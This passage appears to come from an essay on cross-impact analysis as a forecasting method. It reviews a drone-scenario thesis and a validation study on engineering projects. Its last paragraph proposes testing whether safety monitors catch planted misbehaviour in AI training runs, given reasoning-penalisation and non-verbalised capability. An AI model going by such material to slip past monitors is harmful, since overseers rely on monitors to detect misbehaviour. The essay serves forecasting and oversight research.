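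Song, Zhang and Lu's *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* applies cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) to energy scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality. Energy models calculate costs and emissions in detail but take assumptions about politics and society as given, and CIB can check whether those assumptions are consistent with each other. It could do the same for quantitative models of AI progress, for instance by testing whether a forecast that assumes rapid automation and steady investment must also assume good oversight.

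Enough time has passed since 2000 for researchers to compare the IPCC storylines with what has happened and see whether the more consistent ones were more accurate. Even if they were, four storylines are too few to prove that consistency measures likelihood, but users would learn more from this harder test than from another check of consistency.

### What the cross-impacts added in a study of drones

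Studies that use probabilities should be easier to test because they make more definite claims, but the main recent examples look too far ahead to be tested yet. The assessment of the Belgian nuclear waste repository was only an illustration, and the study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces looked ahead to 2035. Roponen and Salo, who developed the method, judged the 3D printing study useful for exploring alternative futures and for giving insights into how the military could benefit.

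*Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method* (Laurila, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, applies the same method to drones in Finland in 2040. It covers seven factors, including the price of civilian drones, the law, how much weight drones can carry and how easily weapons can destroy them. Each factor has three possible outcomes, which gives 2,187 scenarios.

In the most probable scenario, nearly everyone owns a civilian drone. The law regulates these drones to some extent, and they can carry twice as much as today. Military drones are hard to detect but cheap to destroy, and they fly themselves under human supervision. The method gives this scenario a probability of 2.95 percent. The ten most probable scenarios are similar and together account for only about 15 percent of the total probability.

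Much of this picture was already in the experts' first answers. Before considering any influences, they had given mass-produced drones a 70 percent chance and near-universal ownership 60 percent. Every outcome in the top scenario was the likeliest for its factor, or tied for likeliest. To see what the cross-impacts contributed, one can multiply the experts' individual probabilities as if the factors were independent and compare the results with Laurila's:

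| Combination | Probability if the factors were independent | Probability with cross-impacts |
|---|---:|---:|
| All seven outcomes of the top scenario | 1.5% | 2.95% |
| Its three outcomes for civilian drones | 21% | 30.9% |
| Its four outcomes for carrying capacity and military drones | 7.2% | 8.22% |

The cross-impacts nearly doubled the probability of the top scenario. Most of the increase came from links among the civilian factors, which is plausible because cheap drones, widespread ownership and tolerant laws tend to occur together. The military factors behaved almost as if they were independent.

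Laurila also found that military factors influence civilian ones more than the reverse. In the experts' matrix, carrying capacity is the only factor that connects the two groups. If it doubles, civilian drones are likely to be common, and if it more than doubles, drones are more likely to be mainly military. This result is less obvious than the top scenario, but it depends on the experts' decision to leave most pairs between the two groups empty.

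The same comparison would be useful in a study of alignment. If experts thought that oversight would probably lag and that AI would probably do most AI research, a scenario with both would rank among the most probable in almost any calculation. An analyst should report how much more probable it is than it would be without any links between events. Otherwise readers may attribute to the matrix a result that came from the experts' initial estimates.

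Laurila could not check the scenarios against events and made only modest claims about their usefulness. The results mainly give information about the individual factors and offer little insight into the broader context. Laurila suggests writing narratives around the most probable scenarios.

### Predictions compared with finished projects

*Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016) compared predictions with events. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of accuracy when they reviewed the method seven years later, so this one is easy to overlook. Murray Turoff, who developed the underlying approach in 1972, was a co-author of the 2016 study.

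The researchers worked with an industrial engineering company that carries out consulting projects. Two of its executives chose 13 events and estimated their probabilities from the company's records and more than 20 years of experience:

- Four events describe the start of a project, such as whether the team is suitable and whether it has identified the customer's needs.
- Five can happen during the project, such as good cooperation from the customer or new requirements.
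- Four are results: delivery on time, a satisfied customer, the planned profit and a better reputation for the company.

In Turoff's method, the probability of event i is

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Gᵢ + Σₖ CᵢₖPₖ))

where Cᵢₖ is the impact of event k on event i, Pₖ is 1 if event k has happened and 0 if it has not, and Gᵢ stands for everything outside the model. The impacts therefore add up before the formula turns them into a probability. When the outcome of event k is still unknown, Pₖ is its estimated probability.

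For on-time delivery, for example, the company's average probabilities for the earlier events give a sum of about 0.4 in the exponent, which corresponds to the 60 percent that the executives had entered. If everything goes well at the start and during the project, the sum is about 8.5 and on-time delivery is almost certain. If the customer then fails to cooperate, the sum falls by 4.34, but the probability is still about 98 percent. If the customer also changes the requirements, the sum falls by another 4.34 and the probability drops to 45 percent. The second problem therefore lowers the probability much more than the first, even though the executives only described how pairs of events influence each other.

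The company then completed 22 projects in the year after the researchers had built the model. For each project, the researchers entered what was known at the start and compared the model's predictions with the other nine events. They then added what had happened during the project and predicted the four results again. The table shows how often the model was wrong:

| Event | Errors using only the start of the project | Errors after adding events during the project |
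|---|---:|---:|
| Customer cooperates | 19% | |
| Customer changes the requirements | 14% | |
| Planning, management and consultants' work are good | 0% for each | |
| Delivery on time | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Planned profit | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Satisfied customer | 0% | 0% |
| Better reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 6.35% | 3.57% |

These percentages fit 21 projects better than 22. With 21, the model made 12 errors in 189 predictions before the update and 3 in 84 after it.

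It is unclear how difficult these predictions were, because Bañuls and colleagues do not report how many of the new projects succeeded. A simple rule would be to predict that each event turns out as it usually does. If the new projects had matched the company's past averages, that rule would have been wrong about 33 percent of the time, far more often than the model. If nearly all the new projects went well, however, always predicting success would also have produced few errors.

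Some of the events, such as whether planning was adequate, are also matters of opinion. If the executives who built the model also judged the outcomes, their expectations could have influenced their judgements. This might partly explain why the model was always right about satisfaction and reputation, while all its errors about the final results were on profit and on-time delivery, which are easier to measure.

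Even with these weaknesses, the study is encouraging because it shows that people who know a subject well can judge events in pairs and produce a model that fits new cases. But the executives had seen many similar projects and learned within about a year whether each had succeeded, while alignment experts have never seen AI do most AI research. Turoff designed his method for events that can happen only once and have no statistical history. This test was possible because the events it covered happen repeatedly.

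Evidence about long-range judgement is scarce for other methods too. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the Delphi method's long-term accuracy. In that study, which covered 30 years, participants correctly predicted whether an event would happen in 14 of 18 scenarios about the US mental health profession. The result does not show how accurate cross-impact analysis is, but it does show that researchers can test long-range forecasts if they record them clearly.

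An AI company could repeat the engineering test with events that recur in its own work. For each training run, it could record whether developers penalised the model's written reasoning, how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and whether interpretability tools are available. A small cross-impact model would predict whether monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and the company could compare the cross-impact model's errors with those of a simple rule based on past runs. After a few dozen runs, the company would know whether its experts understand these influences in current models. It would still have to rely on their judgement for a milestone that happens only once.
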